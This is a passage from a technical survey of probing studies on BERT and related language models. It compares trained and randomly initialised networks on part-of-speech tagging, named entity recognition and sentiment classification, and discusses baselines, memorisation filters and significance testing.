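The fully random mBERT scored 26 points above the majority class on words that were not marked in the probe's training data, probably because of their endings. mBERT split the marked words into 3.1 pieces on average, and the probe used the last piece in 98% of the tasks. A new word often has an ending that appeared in training, and that ending always has the same random embedding. The rest of the sentence had little effect on the random models' accuracy, which changed by less than 1 point when Acs and colleagues masked the neighbouring words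 or shuffled the sentence.

Random layers also made trained embeddings harder to use. A probe on mBERT's trained layer 0 alone scored about 80%, but one on the model with trained embeddings and random layers scored 73.5%. The trained blocks added about 10 points over layer 0 and 17 over the partly random model.

Acs and colleagues decided not to use random models as their main baseline, because such models mostly reflect word identity. They instead used an LSTM that reads the sentence character by character and is trained only on the 2,000 labelled sentences. It averaged 85.0%, only 5.4 points below mBERT. The LSTM shows how well a small network can learn the task when all of its weights are trained on the labels, while the untrained mBERT shows how much of the label a probe can recover from the same architecture without pre-training. The 5.4-point gap therefore doesn't mean that pre-training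 contributed only 5.4 points to mBERT's hidden states.

These experiments provide little evidence about how much untrained networks differ from one another. Zhang and Bowman tried two random initialisations, whose tagging scores never differed by more than 0.4 points. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes tagging in its test against 100 untrained BERTs, described in the section on sentiment classification.

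### Whether tagging comes first

Older language software often tagged each word's part of speech first, then analysed the syntax, and then worked out who did what to whom and which phrases referred to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues argued that BERT's layers follow the same order.

"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" relies mainly on a series of small non-linear probes. The first was trained on layer 0, the second on layers 0 and 1, and so on, to measure how much each added layer improved the score. The paper then averages the layer numbers, weighted by these improvements. If layers 1, 2 and 5 added 4, 2 and 1 points, the result would be (1×4 + 2×2 + 5×1) / 7, or about 1.9. In the 24-layer BERT-large, part-of-speech tagging had the lowest average, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference.

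In 2022, Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined these figures in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and called the evidence for a pipeline "at best, inconclusive". The averages correlated strongly with the traditional order of the tasks (r = 0.93), but so did a measure of how unevenly the improvements were distributed over the layers (r = −0.87). A high average can reflect evenly spread improvements rather than a large improvement at a late layer. If a task improved by the same amount at each of 24 layers, its average would be 12.5, well above that of tagging. For every task, the largest single improvement came within the first four layers.

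Niu and colleagues also ranked the layers by the size of their improvement and compared the ranking with depth, using a coefficient that is high when the early layers bring the largest improvements. Part-of-speech tagging had the highest coefficient of the eight tasks, at 0.66, which supports the claim that tags become readable early. The order of the other tasks is less certain, since coreference, which should come late, had a coefficient of 0.43, slightly above the 0.41 for phrase structure.

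Liu and colleagues found that layers 6 and 8 were best, which is consistent with the early improvements because the first two blocks also brought most of the rise in their results. The later blocks added smaller amounts, presumably on harder words. Acs and colleagues found a slower rise for grammatical features across languages, with single layers matching the weighted sum of all layers only near the top. It is therefore fair to say that tagging happens in the early layers for most English words, but not for every grammatical label.

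High tagging accuracy in an early layer is also weak evidence that training produced a pipeline. In almost every network Zhang and Bowman tested, including the untrained ones, the first LSTM layer gave higher tagging accuracy than the second. They attributed this to the architecture rather than to the training task.

### Reading the neighbouring words

A probe receives only one token's vector, but self-attention has already mixed information about other words into it. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured how much of that information a probe can recover. They trained small non-linear probes to predict a nearby word, out of 8,282 candidates, from a single BERT-base hidden state.

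| Word to name | Accuracy at the best layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | 62.3% | 3 |
| Previous word | 51.2% | 2 |
| Two words away | 24.2% | 6 |
| Three words away | 14.7% | 5 |

At layer 0, these probes identified neighbouring words with only 6% to 12% accuracy, which reflects how well one word predicts the next. The increase in later layers shows that the hidden states contain fairly exact information about a word's neighbours.

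Kunz and Kuhlmann proposed the context-only hypothesis, that a probe learns its task solely from the identities of the neighbouring words. In "she paid the parking fine", a probe that can recover "parking" from BERT's vector for "fine" could learn from labelled examples that "fine" is a noun after that word, even if BERT doesn't represent nouns at all. They argue that the usual baselines can't rule out this explanation. Layer 0 and control tasks contain no information about neighbours, so a probe that beats them may still rely on context alone. Untrained networks do contain this information, but a trained network may store it in a form that is easier to use.

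For some labels, the neighbouring word is the main source of information. A Hindi noun takes the oblique case only when a postposition governs it. Acs and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the credit for correct predictions among the words of the sentence, and the word after the noun received 67.7%. A probe that predicts Hindi case correctly could therefore be detecting postpositions.

The English tagging results are evidence against the most literal version of the hypothesis, in which the probe memorises exact word combinations. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, probes recovered neighbouring words better from untrained LSTMs than from trained ones, but tagged less accurately when using the untrained LSTMs. As further evidence, the trained network reached 94.8% with only 400 labelled sentences, even though few exact pairs such as "parking fine" occur twice in that many sentences.

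A looser version of this explanation is harder to rule out. Kunz and Kuhlmann note that a probe may not need to recover the exact neighbour if it can recover a similar word. If "parking", "speeding" and "library" leave similar traces in the next word's vector, one labelled example of "parking fine" could help the probe tag "fine" after any of them. That would explain why the probe needs little data, but it would also mean that BERT had learned during pre-training to group words by usage, which is a large part of what a part-of-speech tag expresses.

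Comparing layers also doesn't show whether tagging accuracy depends on more than information about nearby words. Information about the immediate neighbours peaks at layers 2 and 3, while tagging accuracy on newspaper text keeps rising until layer 6, where there are 22% fewer errors than at layer 3. A wider window of context could explain the later improvement, because information about words two and three positions away peaks at layers 5 and 6.

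Kunz and Kuhlmann also warn against assuming that a weaker probe isolates real linguistic structure. Their probe for naming the grammatical relation between two words did better on layer 0 than on layer 6 when it had 1,024 or fewer training examples. They suggest that common words such as "the" are easier to recognise at layer 0, so the probe learns the simplest relations sooner there. Zhang and Bowman's smallest training set of about 400 sentences still contained several thousand words, which may be why the hidden layer kept its advantage on tagging.

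A few nearby words are usually enough to determine a word's part of speech. High tagging accuracy therefore supports the claim that BERT's hidden states reflect word classes in local context, but it doesn't require BERT to represent the structure of the whole sentence.

### Inflection and word identity in newer models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used linear probes to predict each word's inflection and lexeme in 25 models, from BERT-base to the 2024 models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Inflection, such as plural or past tense, is close to a fine-grained part-of-speech tag. A lexeme is a word's base form, so "walk" and "walked" share a label.

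| Depth in the network | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, inflection | 93.4% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 96.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, inflection | 91.2% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| BERT-base, lexeme | 85.8% | 77.3% | 66.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lexeme | 86.4% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% |

On English text, the newer Llama model has almost the same inflection curve as BERT. Both start above 90% with no context, gain a few points and decline slightly at the end. Word identity fades with depth in both, but much less in Llama. Llama predicts the next word instead of a masked one and has about 70 times as many parameters, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

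Word identity fades in BERT's later layers, so these layers provide better evidence than their accuracy alone suggests. On Li and Subramani's control task for inflection, the probe's accuracy in BERT-base falls from 58.6% at layer 0 to 34.2% at layer 12, which shows that it can memorise much less at layer 12. Its accuracy on the real task is still slightly higher there than at layer 0. Selectivity, which is real accuracy minus control accuracy, therefore rises from 34.8 to 60.9 points.

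Li and Subramani also compared attention outputs with the residual stream, the running sum that residual connections carry from block to block. In the middle layers, probes recovered the lexeme with roughly 60% to 90% accuracy from the residual stream, but only 20% to 40% from the attention outputs. This fits the earlier account of how word identity survives random blocks.

They used random labels as their control, not an untrained network, but they also probed checkpoints of two models from different points in pre-training. The earliest Pythia-6.9B checkpoint came from the first of 143,000 training steps, when the weights were still almost random. Inflection accuracy was already high at that point and improved only slightly afterwards. Selectivity rose quickly over the first few checkpoints and then levelled off.

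## Named entity recognition

A linear probe recognises names far better from a trained BERT than from an untrained one, but two features of the test data distort the gap. Most words are not part of a name, and many test items also occur in the probe's training data. The measured gap between the same two networks ranges from 14 to 52 percentage points, depending on the dataset and on how the experimenters treat the repeated items.

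These figures come from Choudhury and Kalra's *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*. They fitted linear probes to layer 12 of BERT-base and to layer 12 of a copy with random weights, then repeated the test without the items a probe could have memorised. They used two entity datasets. In CoNLL-2003, a collection of Reuters news stories, the probe labels every word as part of a person, location, organisation or miscellaneous name, or as "not an entity". In OntoNotes, the probe receives only the names and chooses their type.

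### The "not an entity" label

Choudhury and Kalra give each filtered score and the percentage by which filtering lowered it, so the original score can be calculated. On CoNLL-2003, the random network scored 54.26% after a drop of 34.47%, so its original score was 54.26 / (1 − 0.3447), or about 82.8%. The trained network's original score was about 96.8%.

The probe on a BERT with random weights had 82.8% accuracy, only slightly better than a program that always answered "not an entity". Spark NLP's *BERT Token Classification* (2021), the documentation of a fine-tuned BERT, lists 8,112 words inside names among the 46,435 words of the CoNLL-2003 test set, so that program would be right for the other 82.5%. The probe on the random BERT labeled only about 125 more words correctly. The probe on a random copy of RoBERTa scored 82.6%, about 25 words better than the constant answer.

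Both probes probably labelled almost every word "not an entity". They could instead have identified some names and mislabelled nearly as many ordinary words, which would give about the same accuracy.

The 14-point gap on CoNLL-2003 is an average over all words, but there was little room for improvement on words outside names. The probe on the trained BERT made about 1,470 errors, so even if all of them were on words inside names, it labelled at least 82% of those words correctly. If the probe on the random BERT labelled almost none of those words correctly, the gap on words inside names is about 80 points.

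OntoNotes avoids this problem because every test item is a name. On this dataset, the trained BERT scored about 92.9% and the untrained one 50.7%.

### Why accuracy and F1 disagree

F1 does not count ordinary words that the probe correctly leaves unlabelled. In *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, a predicted name counts as correct only if it matches the real one exactly. The following sentence, adapted from an example by Tjong Kim Sang in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2002 Shared Task*, has four names and 16 tokens, including punctuation: "Wolff, a journalist in Argentina, once played with Del Bosque in Real Madrid."

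| Probe's output | Tokens right | Names right | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not an entity" throughout | 10 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 63% | 0% |
| Correct, except that "Madrid" is a location | 15 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 94% | 67% |

In the second row, one wrong token lowers the F1 score by a third. The probe misses the organisation "Real Madrid" and predicts two false names, "Real" and "Madrid". Its precision is therefore 3/5 and its recall 3/4. A linear probe is prone to this kind of error because it labels each word without using the labels of its neighbours.

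Accuracy is also higher than F1 on real data. Spark NLP's fine-tuned BERT has an accuracy of 97.83% but an F1 of 88.77%. It mislabels only about 1,000 words, but it misses or mislabels about 600 of the 5,648 names. Frozen BERT-base has an accuracy of 96.8% at layer 12, where Liu and colleagues measured an F1 of 80.64% with a linear probe. Fine-tuning appears to add about 1 point of accuracy and 8 points of F1, although these figures come from separate experiments.

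A high F1 is also much harder to reach by memorisation. The baseline for the CoNLL-2003 task labelled a name in the test data only if it had appeared in the training data with a single type. It had a precision of 71.91%, a recall of 50.90% and an F1 of 59.61%. The training stories date from August 1996 and the test stories from December, so many of the test names were probably new.

This list of names would also beat the random BERT on accuracy. It found about 2,870 names correctly and made about 1,120 wrong predictions, so it very likely gained more correct word labels than it lost. The linear probe on the random BERT recovered less than this simple lookup would, probably because each name is rare and a linear probe on random vectors memorises frequent words first.

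Choudhury and Kalra report only accuracy on these datasets, not the F1 score that would show how many names the untrained BERT's probe found. The closest substitute is an untrained ELMo, which a later section covers.

### Removing the items a probe could memorise

Choudhury and Kalra found that training items recur in the test data of almost all 17 probing datasets they examined. If "Google" is always an organisation in the training data, the probe can label it correctly in the test data without using the context. They removed the repeated items from the test data and measured the same probes' accuracy on the rest. They ran the same test on three part-of-speech datasets. The unfiltered scores in this table are calculated from the reported drops in accuracy.

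| Dataset | All items: trained | All items: random | Gap | Filtered: trained | Filtered: random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 entities | 96.8% | 82.8% | 14.0 | 87.96% | 54.26% | 33.7 |
| OntoNotes entities | 92.9% | 50.7% | 42.2 | 87.95% | 35.83% | 52.1 |
| English Web Treebank tags | 94.4% | 63.5% | 30.9 | 79.74% | 25.93% | 53.8 |
| Penn Treebank tags | 96.8% | 66.0% | 30.7 | 83.33% | 24.79% | 58.5 |
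| OntoNotes tags | 96.5% | 62.1% | 34.5 | 81.62% | 17.43% | 64.2 |

The tagging scores calculated for the trained network are within a point of Liu and colleagues' results for layer 12, which suggests that the division gives the right scores.

Filtering widens every gap between the trained and untrained networks by 10 to 30 points. On OntoNotes entities, the trained network loses 5 points and the untrained one loses 15. With the trained network's vectors, the probe can still assign a type to most names it has not memorised, presumably because their vectors resemble those of similar names or reflect the surrounding words.

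The filtered score for CoNLL-2003 still includes the "not an entity" label. The random BERT scored 54.26% and the random RoBERTa 54.42%. Scores this close would be expected if both probes labeled every word "not an entity". In that case, about 54% of the words left after filtering are outside any name, and the random networks again contributed almost nothing.

### Whether the filtered comparison is fair

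The filter favours the trained network by design, because an untrained network mainly preserves word identity and the filter removes the items for which word identity is enough to predict the label. The filtered comparison is a reasonable test of whether BERT generalises beyond memorised items, but it overstates BERT's advantage on ordinary text.

The accuracy on the removed items shows how much this matters. It can be calculated from the overall score, the filtered score and the share of items the filter removed.

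| Dataset | Share removed | Trained, removed items | Random, removed items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 entities | 86.9% | 98.2% | 87.1% | 11.1 |
| OntoNotes entities | 70.5% | 95.0% | 56.9% | 38.1 |
| English Web Treebank tags | 89.7% | 96.1% | 67.8% | 28.3 |
| Penn Treebank tags | 97.1% | 97.2% | 67.3% | 29.9 |
| OntoNotes tags | 98.1% | 96.8% | 62.9% | 33.9 |

BERT is well ahead of the untrained network even on items that a probe could have memorised, so filtering did not create the gap. Nor did filtering reveal a hidden gap, because BERT already led by 14 to 42 points in Choudhury and Kalra's linear probe results before any items were removed. They nevertheless argue that repeated items largely explain why trained and random encoders often have similar scores.

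The removed items also show that the random network is a poor lookup table. Its probe gave the right tag to only two thirds of the removed words in the Penn Treebank. Zhang and Bowman's rule, which gives each word its most frequent tag, was right for about 90% of all words. BERT leads that rule by about 7 points on the Penn Treebank, compared with 31 points over the random network.

Filtering the test set widens the gap between the trained and random networks in percentage points but shrinks the relative reduction in errors. On CoNLL-2003, the gap grows from 14 to 34 points, but the trained network makes 82% fewer errors than the random network on the full test set and 74% fewer on the filtered one. The two measures move in opposite directions on all five datasets. On the Penn Treebank, for example, the reduction in errors falls from 90% to 78%. The filtered items are harder for both networks,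 which leaves more room for a large difference in points.

It is not entirely clear which items the first filter removed. The paper describes them as items that occur in the training data with only one label, and describes a second filter for items with several labels, based on how often each label occurs. These two groups should not overlap, but their shares for the Penn Treebank are 97% and 42%, which add up to more than 100%. More plausibly, the first filter removed every item that had occurred in training at least once with its correct label. It would then have removed "fine" as a noun from the test data if the word had ever been a noun in training, even if it was usually an adjective.

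If that reading is right, the filtered test contains mostly new words, plus a few familiar words with a label they never had in training. It measures how well the probe handles unfamiliar vocabulary, and gives little evidence about whether BERT's layers identify the right tag for a word that can take several. Trained embeddings alone could account for much of the gap on the filtered test, since they already place new words near similar known ones. Probing layer 0 would show how much, but Choudhury and Kalra tested only the top layer.

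Filtering does not guarantee a large gap. On another Penn Treebank task, which tests whether two words are directly linked in the grammar of a sentence, the trained BERT scored 64.45% after filtering and the random one 63.14%. The study averaged the two words' vectors, which may have discarded the information the task requires. The large gaps for entities and tags therefore depend on what a linear probe can extract from the vectors, as well as on the removal of repeated items.

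The unfiltered gap is the relevant figure for ordinary text, preferably reported with a lookup rule's score, while the filtered gap is more informative for new names. Both gaps should be reported, because the filtered Penn Treebank score is based on only about 1,600 of the 56,684 test words.

### Entity labels layer by layer

Entity labels become readable more gradually than parts of speech. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each layer of BERT-base on CoNLL-2003. F1 peaked at 82.71% in layer 9, compared with 53.22% for the static GloVe vectors. The last two rows of the table show, for each layer, what share of the rise from layer 0 to the best layer BERT had reached.

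| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity F1 | 53.50% | 66.94% | 71.08% | 77.28% | 80.81% | 82.71% | 80.64% |
| Share of rise, entities | 0% | 46% | 60% | 81% | 93% | 100% | 93% |
| Share of rise, Penn Treebank tags | 0% | 55% | 83% | 95% | 100% | 96% | 88% |

After two blocks, part-of-speech tagging has reached 83% of its eventual gain and named entity recognition 60%. Classifying names probably requires more context, since a neighbouring word is often enough to determine a part of speech but may not show whether "Washington" is a person, a city or a government.

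Spelling also matters. ELMo's character-based layer 0 reached an F1 of 64.39%, 11 points above BERT's layer 0. The best layer of OpenAI's first transformer language model reached only 58.14%. Liu and colleagues point out that it was the only model trained on lower-case text, which lacks the capital letters that mark most English names. It read text only from left to right, which could also explain its low score.

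The choice of layer has a larger effect in the 24-layer BERT-large, where F1 peaked at 84.44% in layer 17 and fell to 74.83% in layer 24. Probing only the last layer would suggest that BERT-large encodes entities less well than BERT-base, although BERT-large's best layer is better.

#### The Dutch models

A study of Dutch found a similar rise and decline. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, probed BERTje, a BERT trained on Dutch, and the multilingual mBERT. Their entity data was Dutch newspaper text from the CoNLL-2002 task. The probe used a small LSTM to combine the vectors of a marked phrase, so it was not linear. The phrase was either a complete name or a stretch of one to three ordinary tokens, so the probe didn't have to find where a name began or ended.

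Accuracy on entities ranged from 97.9% to 99.1% across layers and models. Most of such data consists of ordinary phrases, which are easy to recognise, and this makes the differences smaller, as it does in CoNLL-2003. The error rate varied more in relative terms, falling by more than half, from 2.1% to 0.9%. On the same Dutch test data, Tjong Kim Sang's list of known names had an F1 of 53.10%. The two results are not directly comparable, because the list also had to find the boundaries of each name, but they show that including ordinary phrases in accuracy can make a task look easy.

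De Vries and colleagues also trained a probe on a weighted average of all layers and examined the learned weights. Across their tasks, the weights peaked between layers 5 and 9 and then declined, and the peak always came earlier in mBERT than in BERTje. They suggest that the last layers go back to encoding the identity of the original word because the model has to output words. This would also explain why Liu and colleagues' entity scores fall after layer 9. But the weights reflect only the training data, and the study had no untrained network for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture.

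Their closer analysis of part-of-speech tags shows why one layer can be better for names and worse for grammar. All 26 probes, one for each layer of each model, agreed on the correct tag for 85% of the test words. Among the rest, probes on early layers more often confused proper nouns with pronouns or auxiliary verbs, while those on late layers more often confused them with adjectives. For example, BERTje's probes tagged "Duitstalig", an adjective for German-language areas, as a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 but tagged it correctly in the first and last layers. The mistake is understandable because the word is related in meaning to the name of a country. CoNLL-2003 counts adjectives such as "Italian" as miscellaneous names, so this similarity could help an entity probe even though it misleads a tagging probe.

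### What a wider probe recovers

A linear probe misses some of the entity information in ELMo. Liu and colleagues compared several probes on ELMo's best layer and obtained these F1 scores on CoNLL-2003:

| Probe on ELMo | F1 |
|---|---|
| Linear | 82.85% |
| One hidden layer of 1,024 units | 87.19% |
| Two-layer bidirectional LSTM and a hidden layer | 90.05% |
| Best specialised system without pre-training | 91.38% |

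Liu and colleagues also tried a small LSTM followed by a linear layer, which can combine information from several words. The probe with a hidden layer uses only one word's vector at a time, but it did about as well, recovering 60% of the difference between the linear probe and the LSTM. They concluded that each word's vector already contained the entity information and that the linear probe lacked the capacity to extract it. But Hewitt and Liang showed with a control task that a wider probe can also memorise more, so part of the gain may come from memorising repeated names.

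Choudhury and Kalra's results for BERT give less reason to think that a linear probe misses much. They also used a hidden layer of 1,024 units. The unfiltered scores below are again calculated from the reported drops.

| Test items | Trained: linear | Trained: wider | Random: linear | Random: wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, all | 96.8% | 96.9% | 82.8% | 85.0% |
| CoNLL-2003, filtered | 87.96% | 86.60% | 54.26% | 57.34% |
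| OntoNotes entities, all | 92.9% | 89.3% | 50.7% | 59.7% |
| OntoNotes entities, filtered | 87.95% | 84.55% | 35.83% | 38.53% |

The wider probe hardly changes the trained BERT's accuracy on CoNLL-2003 but lowers it by more than 3 points on OntoNotes. Such a probe can in principle compute the same function as a linear one, so the lower score must come from how the probe was trained, not from missing information in BERT's vectors. Each probe was trained for only three passes over the data. The CoNLL-2003 result doesn't contradict the ELMo result, because a small change in accuracy can correspond to a change of several points in F1.

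The wider probe raises the untrained BERT's score in every row, so the gap between it and the trained BERT always narrows. On OntoNotes entities, the untrained BERT's score rises by 9 points on all items but by less than 3 on the filtered ones. Most of the 9-point gain therefore comes from names the probe had already seen in training.

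## Sentiment classification

In the sentiment comparison with the largest number of untrained copies of BERT, which used 1,000 labelled film-review texts, no layer of BERT-base scored significantly higher than the 100 copies with random weights. However, the test can detect only gaps that are large compared with the differences among the untrained copies. With probes trained on much more data, BERT does improve on averaged word vectors, but only by about 4 points on the standard film-review task. Both results depend on how well a probe can predict a text's sentiment from single words such as "funny" and "dull".

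### A test against 100 untrained copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* produces a false positive for sentiment with a randomly initialised BERT. The paper averages the token vectors of 300 IMDb sentences in each layer, finds the main directions in which these averages vary, and correlates each direction with the sentiment label. Several correlations have a p-value below 0.05, but about one in 20 would by chance, and a correction for multiple tests should remove them. Researchers got a similar false positive in 2009 when they scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of the brain appeared to respond because the standard analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

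The harder case is a result that is well above chance but no better than a random network would give. The paper's main sentiment experiment tests for this by training a linear probe on the averaged vectors of each BERT-base layer. It uses 1,000 IMDb sentences in ten-fold cross-validation, so a probe trained on 900 sentences predicts the other 100, and each sentence serves as a test item once. The paper then repeats the procedure on 100 random reinitialisations of the same architecture and computes

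$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

Here $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained layer's accuracy, $T_b$ is the accuracy of untrained copy $b$ at the same layer, and $B$ is the number of untrained copies, 100. The formula counts the trained network along with the untrained copies. If pre-training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so its chance of coming first would be 1/101.

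| Untrained copies that match or beat the trained layer | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0099 |
| 4 | 0.0495 |
| 5 | 0.0594 |
| 20 | 0.208 |

The first row has the smallest p-value possible with 100 copies. The false-positive rate is correct for any number of copies, and with 20, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.048.

Every trained layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the untrained copies. At the usual threshold of 0.05, this means that at each layer at least five of the 100 untrained networks did as well as the trained one. The effect size relative to the untrained copies rose clearly in the later layers, so pre-training may well help there, although the difference was not statistically significant.

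### The same test on parts of speech

The paper applied the same test to part-of-speech tags, using 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and only those layers significantly outperformed the untrained copies. The paper cautions that the other layers still contain information about tags, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers. It therefore proposes measuring "the pretrained model's increment" over the randomised one.

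This explanation fits the earlier lookup account, but the last layers' failure is hard to reconcile with other tagging results. Choudhury and Kalra measured a gap of about 31 points at layer 12 on the Penn Treebank, and Zhang and Bowman's two random LSTMs never differed by more than 0.4 points. A gap that large with so little variation would easily pass the test, so the untrained copies here must have scored much higher or varied much more. Higher scores are plausible because Choudhury and Kalra trained each probe for only three passes over the data, which may have been too few for random vectors.

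The individual p-values also overstate the evidence for the tagging result, because each layer is a separate test. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0042. No layer can reach that with 100 copies; at least 239 would be needed. Comparing each network's best layer would be simpler, because it requires only one test.

### Sentiment words, negation and contrast

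An untrained network can do well on sentiment because many reviews contain words that indicate whether they are positive or negative. A linear probe on averaged token vectors in effect averages a score for each word, as described earlier. For example, it might learn +2 for "funny", +1 for "warm", −2 for "dull", −1 for "not" and zero for everything else. The table shows the sum of the scores, which has the same sign as the average.

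| Sentence | Sum | Prediction | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and very funny film | +3 | positive | positive |
| The film is dull | −2 | negative | negative |
| The film is not funny | +1 | positive | negative |
| The film is not dull | −3 | negative | positive |
| Dull at first but finally funny | 0 | undecided | positive |
| Funny at first but finally dull | 0 | undecided | negative |

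Changing the word scores can't fix both sentences with "not" while keeping the other two correct. The probe has to score "funny" above "dull" to separate "The film is funny" from "The film is dull", but "dull" above "funny" to separate "The film is not funny" from "The film is not dull". A score of −3 for "not" would correct the first negated sentence but leave the second one wrong. The four sentences are arranged like the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class, so no single line can separate the two classes.

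The last two rows contain exactly the same words, so any method that ignores word order must give them the same label. To label both correctly, a network has to represent that the word after "but finally" determines the overall sentiment. Linguists use the term composition for the way the meaning of the whole depends on how its parts combine. A trained BERT can change the vector for "funny" when "not" precedes it, so the probe can score the word differently. Random blocks also mix neighbouring words into each vector, but few combinations such as "not dull" are likely to occur often enough in 900 training sentences for a probe to learn them.

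*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that a task whose labels are not linearly decodable from the tokens would be a useful contrast. Negated sentences are a natural candidate, but they also need a suitable baseline. In a test made up only of sets of four like the one above, a word-score probe could get 75% right by scoring the plain sentences correctly and calling every sentence with "not" negative. So 70% accuracy would not be evidence of composition, even though guessing would give only 50%.

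A word-count baseline shows how accurately a label can be predicted without word order. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trains linear probes on averaged hidden states at every layer of language models, using pairs of sentences with opposite labels. For one task, moral judgements that depend on a combination of words, the probe must beat a classifier based on TF-IDF by at least 10 points. TF-IDF represents a text by its word counts, giving rare words more weight, and ignores word order. The sentiment probes are trained the same way but don't have to beat this baseline. The paper treats sentiment as readable from the first layer where the probe reaches at least 60% accuracy, a level that word scores alone can reach on many sentiment datasets.

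### Probes trained on more data

The 900 training sentences in the IMDb experiment are few for sentiment research. SST-2 has 70,042 labelled items, according to *A Trainable Optimal Transport Embedding for Feature Aggregation* (2020). *Sentence-BERT* (2019) reports linear probes (logistic regression) on frozen BERT vectors for several complete datasets, including SST, the treebank on which SST-2 is based. GloVe and fastText are static word vectors, so averaging them discards word order.

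| Vectors | SST | Other film-review snippets | Customer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 80.18% | 77.25% | 78.30% |
| fastText, averaged | 82.15% | 77.96% | 79.23% |
| BERT, averaged | 84.40% | 78.66% | 86.25% |
| BERT, CLS token | 84.13% | 78.68% | 84.85% |
| Sentence-BERT, base size | 88.96% | 83.64% | 89.43% |

A classifier using averaged GloVe vectors labels four out of five SST sentences correctly, so sentiment words are usually enough. BERT raises accuracy by 4.2 points, which removes 21% of the remaining errors. Its gain over GloVe is 8.0 points on customer reviews but only 1.4 on the other film-review dataset. On SST, BERT beats fastText by 2.3 points, so the size of its advantage depends on which word vectors it is compared with.

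None of these comparisons includes an untrained BERT. Its representations reflect some context but, unlike GloVe and fastText vectors, don't capture the similarity in meaning between "funny" and "amusing". The closest substitutes are random sentence encoders, which score about 81% on SST-2 and are covered in the next section.

As with ambiguous words in tagging, a small overall gain can hide a large improvement on the sentences that need composition. Suppose that 10% of test sentences depend on negation or contrast, and that a classifier using word scores gets 30% of these and 86% of the others right. Its overall accuracy is then 80.4%. A network that got 70% of the first group and still 86% of the others right would score 84.4%. These proportions are invented, but the totals are close to the SST scores for GloVe and BERT. The same 4-point gain could also come entirely from better vectors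 for rare words. To distinguish between these explanations, experimenters would have to score the sentences with negation or contrast separately.

A linear probe also understates how well BERT can classify sentiment after fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT-base's weights and reported 93.5% accuracy on SST-2, with less than half the frozen model's error rate. Fine-tuning on entailment labels, without any sentiment labels, also helps. A linear probe on Sentence-BERT, which was trained this way, scored 4.6 points higher on SST than one on averaged BERT vectors. Entailment data contain many contradictions, which may have made negation easier to read from the vectors, but the training could also have improved the vectors in other ways.

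#### Layers and pooling

Sentiment becomes easier to classify towards the top layers of BERT, unlike parts of speech, which are easiest to classify from the middle layers. In *Universal Text Representation from BERT*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019) probed each layer with logistic regression on several text-classification tasks, including sentiment. The top layers generally gave the best results, which agrees with the rising effect sizes in the IMDb experiment. Using a larger probe made no significant difference, so a linear probe could recover most of the labels that the larger one could.

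Ma and colleagues also compared ways of reducing a text to one vector, scoring each as a percentage of the best model's result on the same task. Over all layers, averaging the tokens scored 95.4 on text classification, and using the CLS token scored 90.7. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) also found that averaging did as well as or better than the CLS token in most layers, although its tasks concerned linguistic properties of sentences. At BERT's output, the difference on SST is only 0.3 points, so averaging probably helps most in the lower layers, where fewer blocks have added information about the other words to the CLS token.

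Averaging is still common in this kind of evaluation. For example, *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) trains a linear head on averaged SST-2 vectors to compare two training objectives. It adds layer normalisation and dropout before the linear step.

### What the IMDb test could detect

The significance test compares the trained network with the best of the untrained copies, so its power depends on how much the copies' scores vary. To reach p < 0.05, the trained layer must beat all but four of them, which means scoring about 1.7 standard deviations above their average if their scores are normally distributed. The trained network's score also has a standard error of about 1.3 points because it is measured on only 1,000 test sentences. The figures below are estimates based on these two assumptions.

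| Standard deviation among untrained copies | Gap with a 50% chance of passing | Gap with an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 2.6 points | 3.6 points |
| 3 points | 5.1 points | 6.2 points |
| 6 points | 10.2 points | 11.3 points |

If the spread among the untrained copies were only 1.5 points, the negative result would be strong evidence that the gap is small. If the spread were 6 points, the test would miss a 10-point gap about half the time. Readers can't tell which case applies from the p-value alone, so a study like this also needs to report the average gap and the spread.

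Increasing the number of untrained copies from 100 to 1,000 would lower the smallest possible p-value to 0.001, but if 7% of untrained networks match the trained one, the p-value would stay close to 0.07. Using more sentences would reduce only the part of the spread that comes from sampling. If some random initialisations preserve sentiment words better than others, the variation between them would remain.

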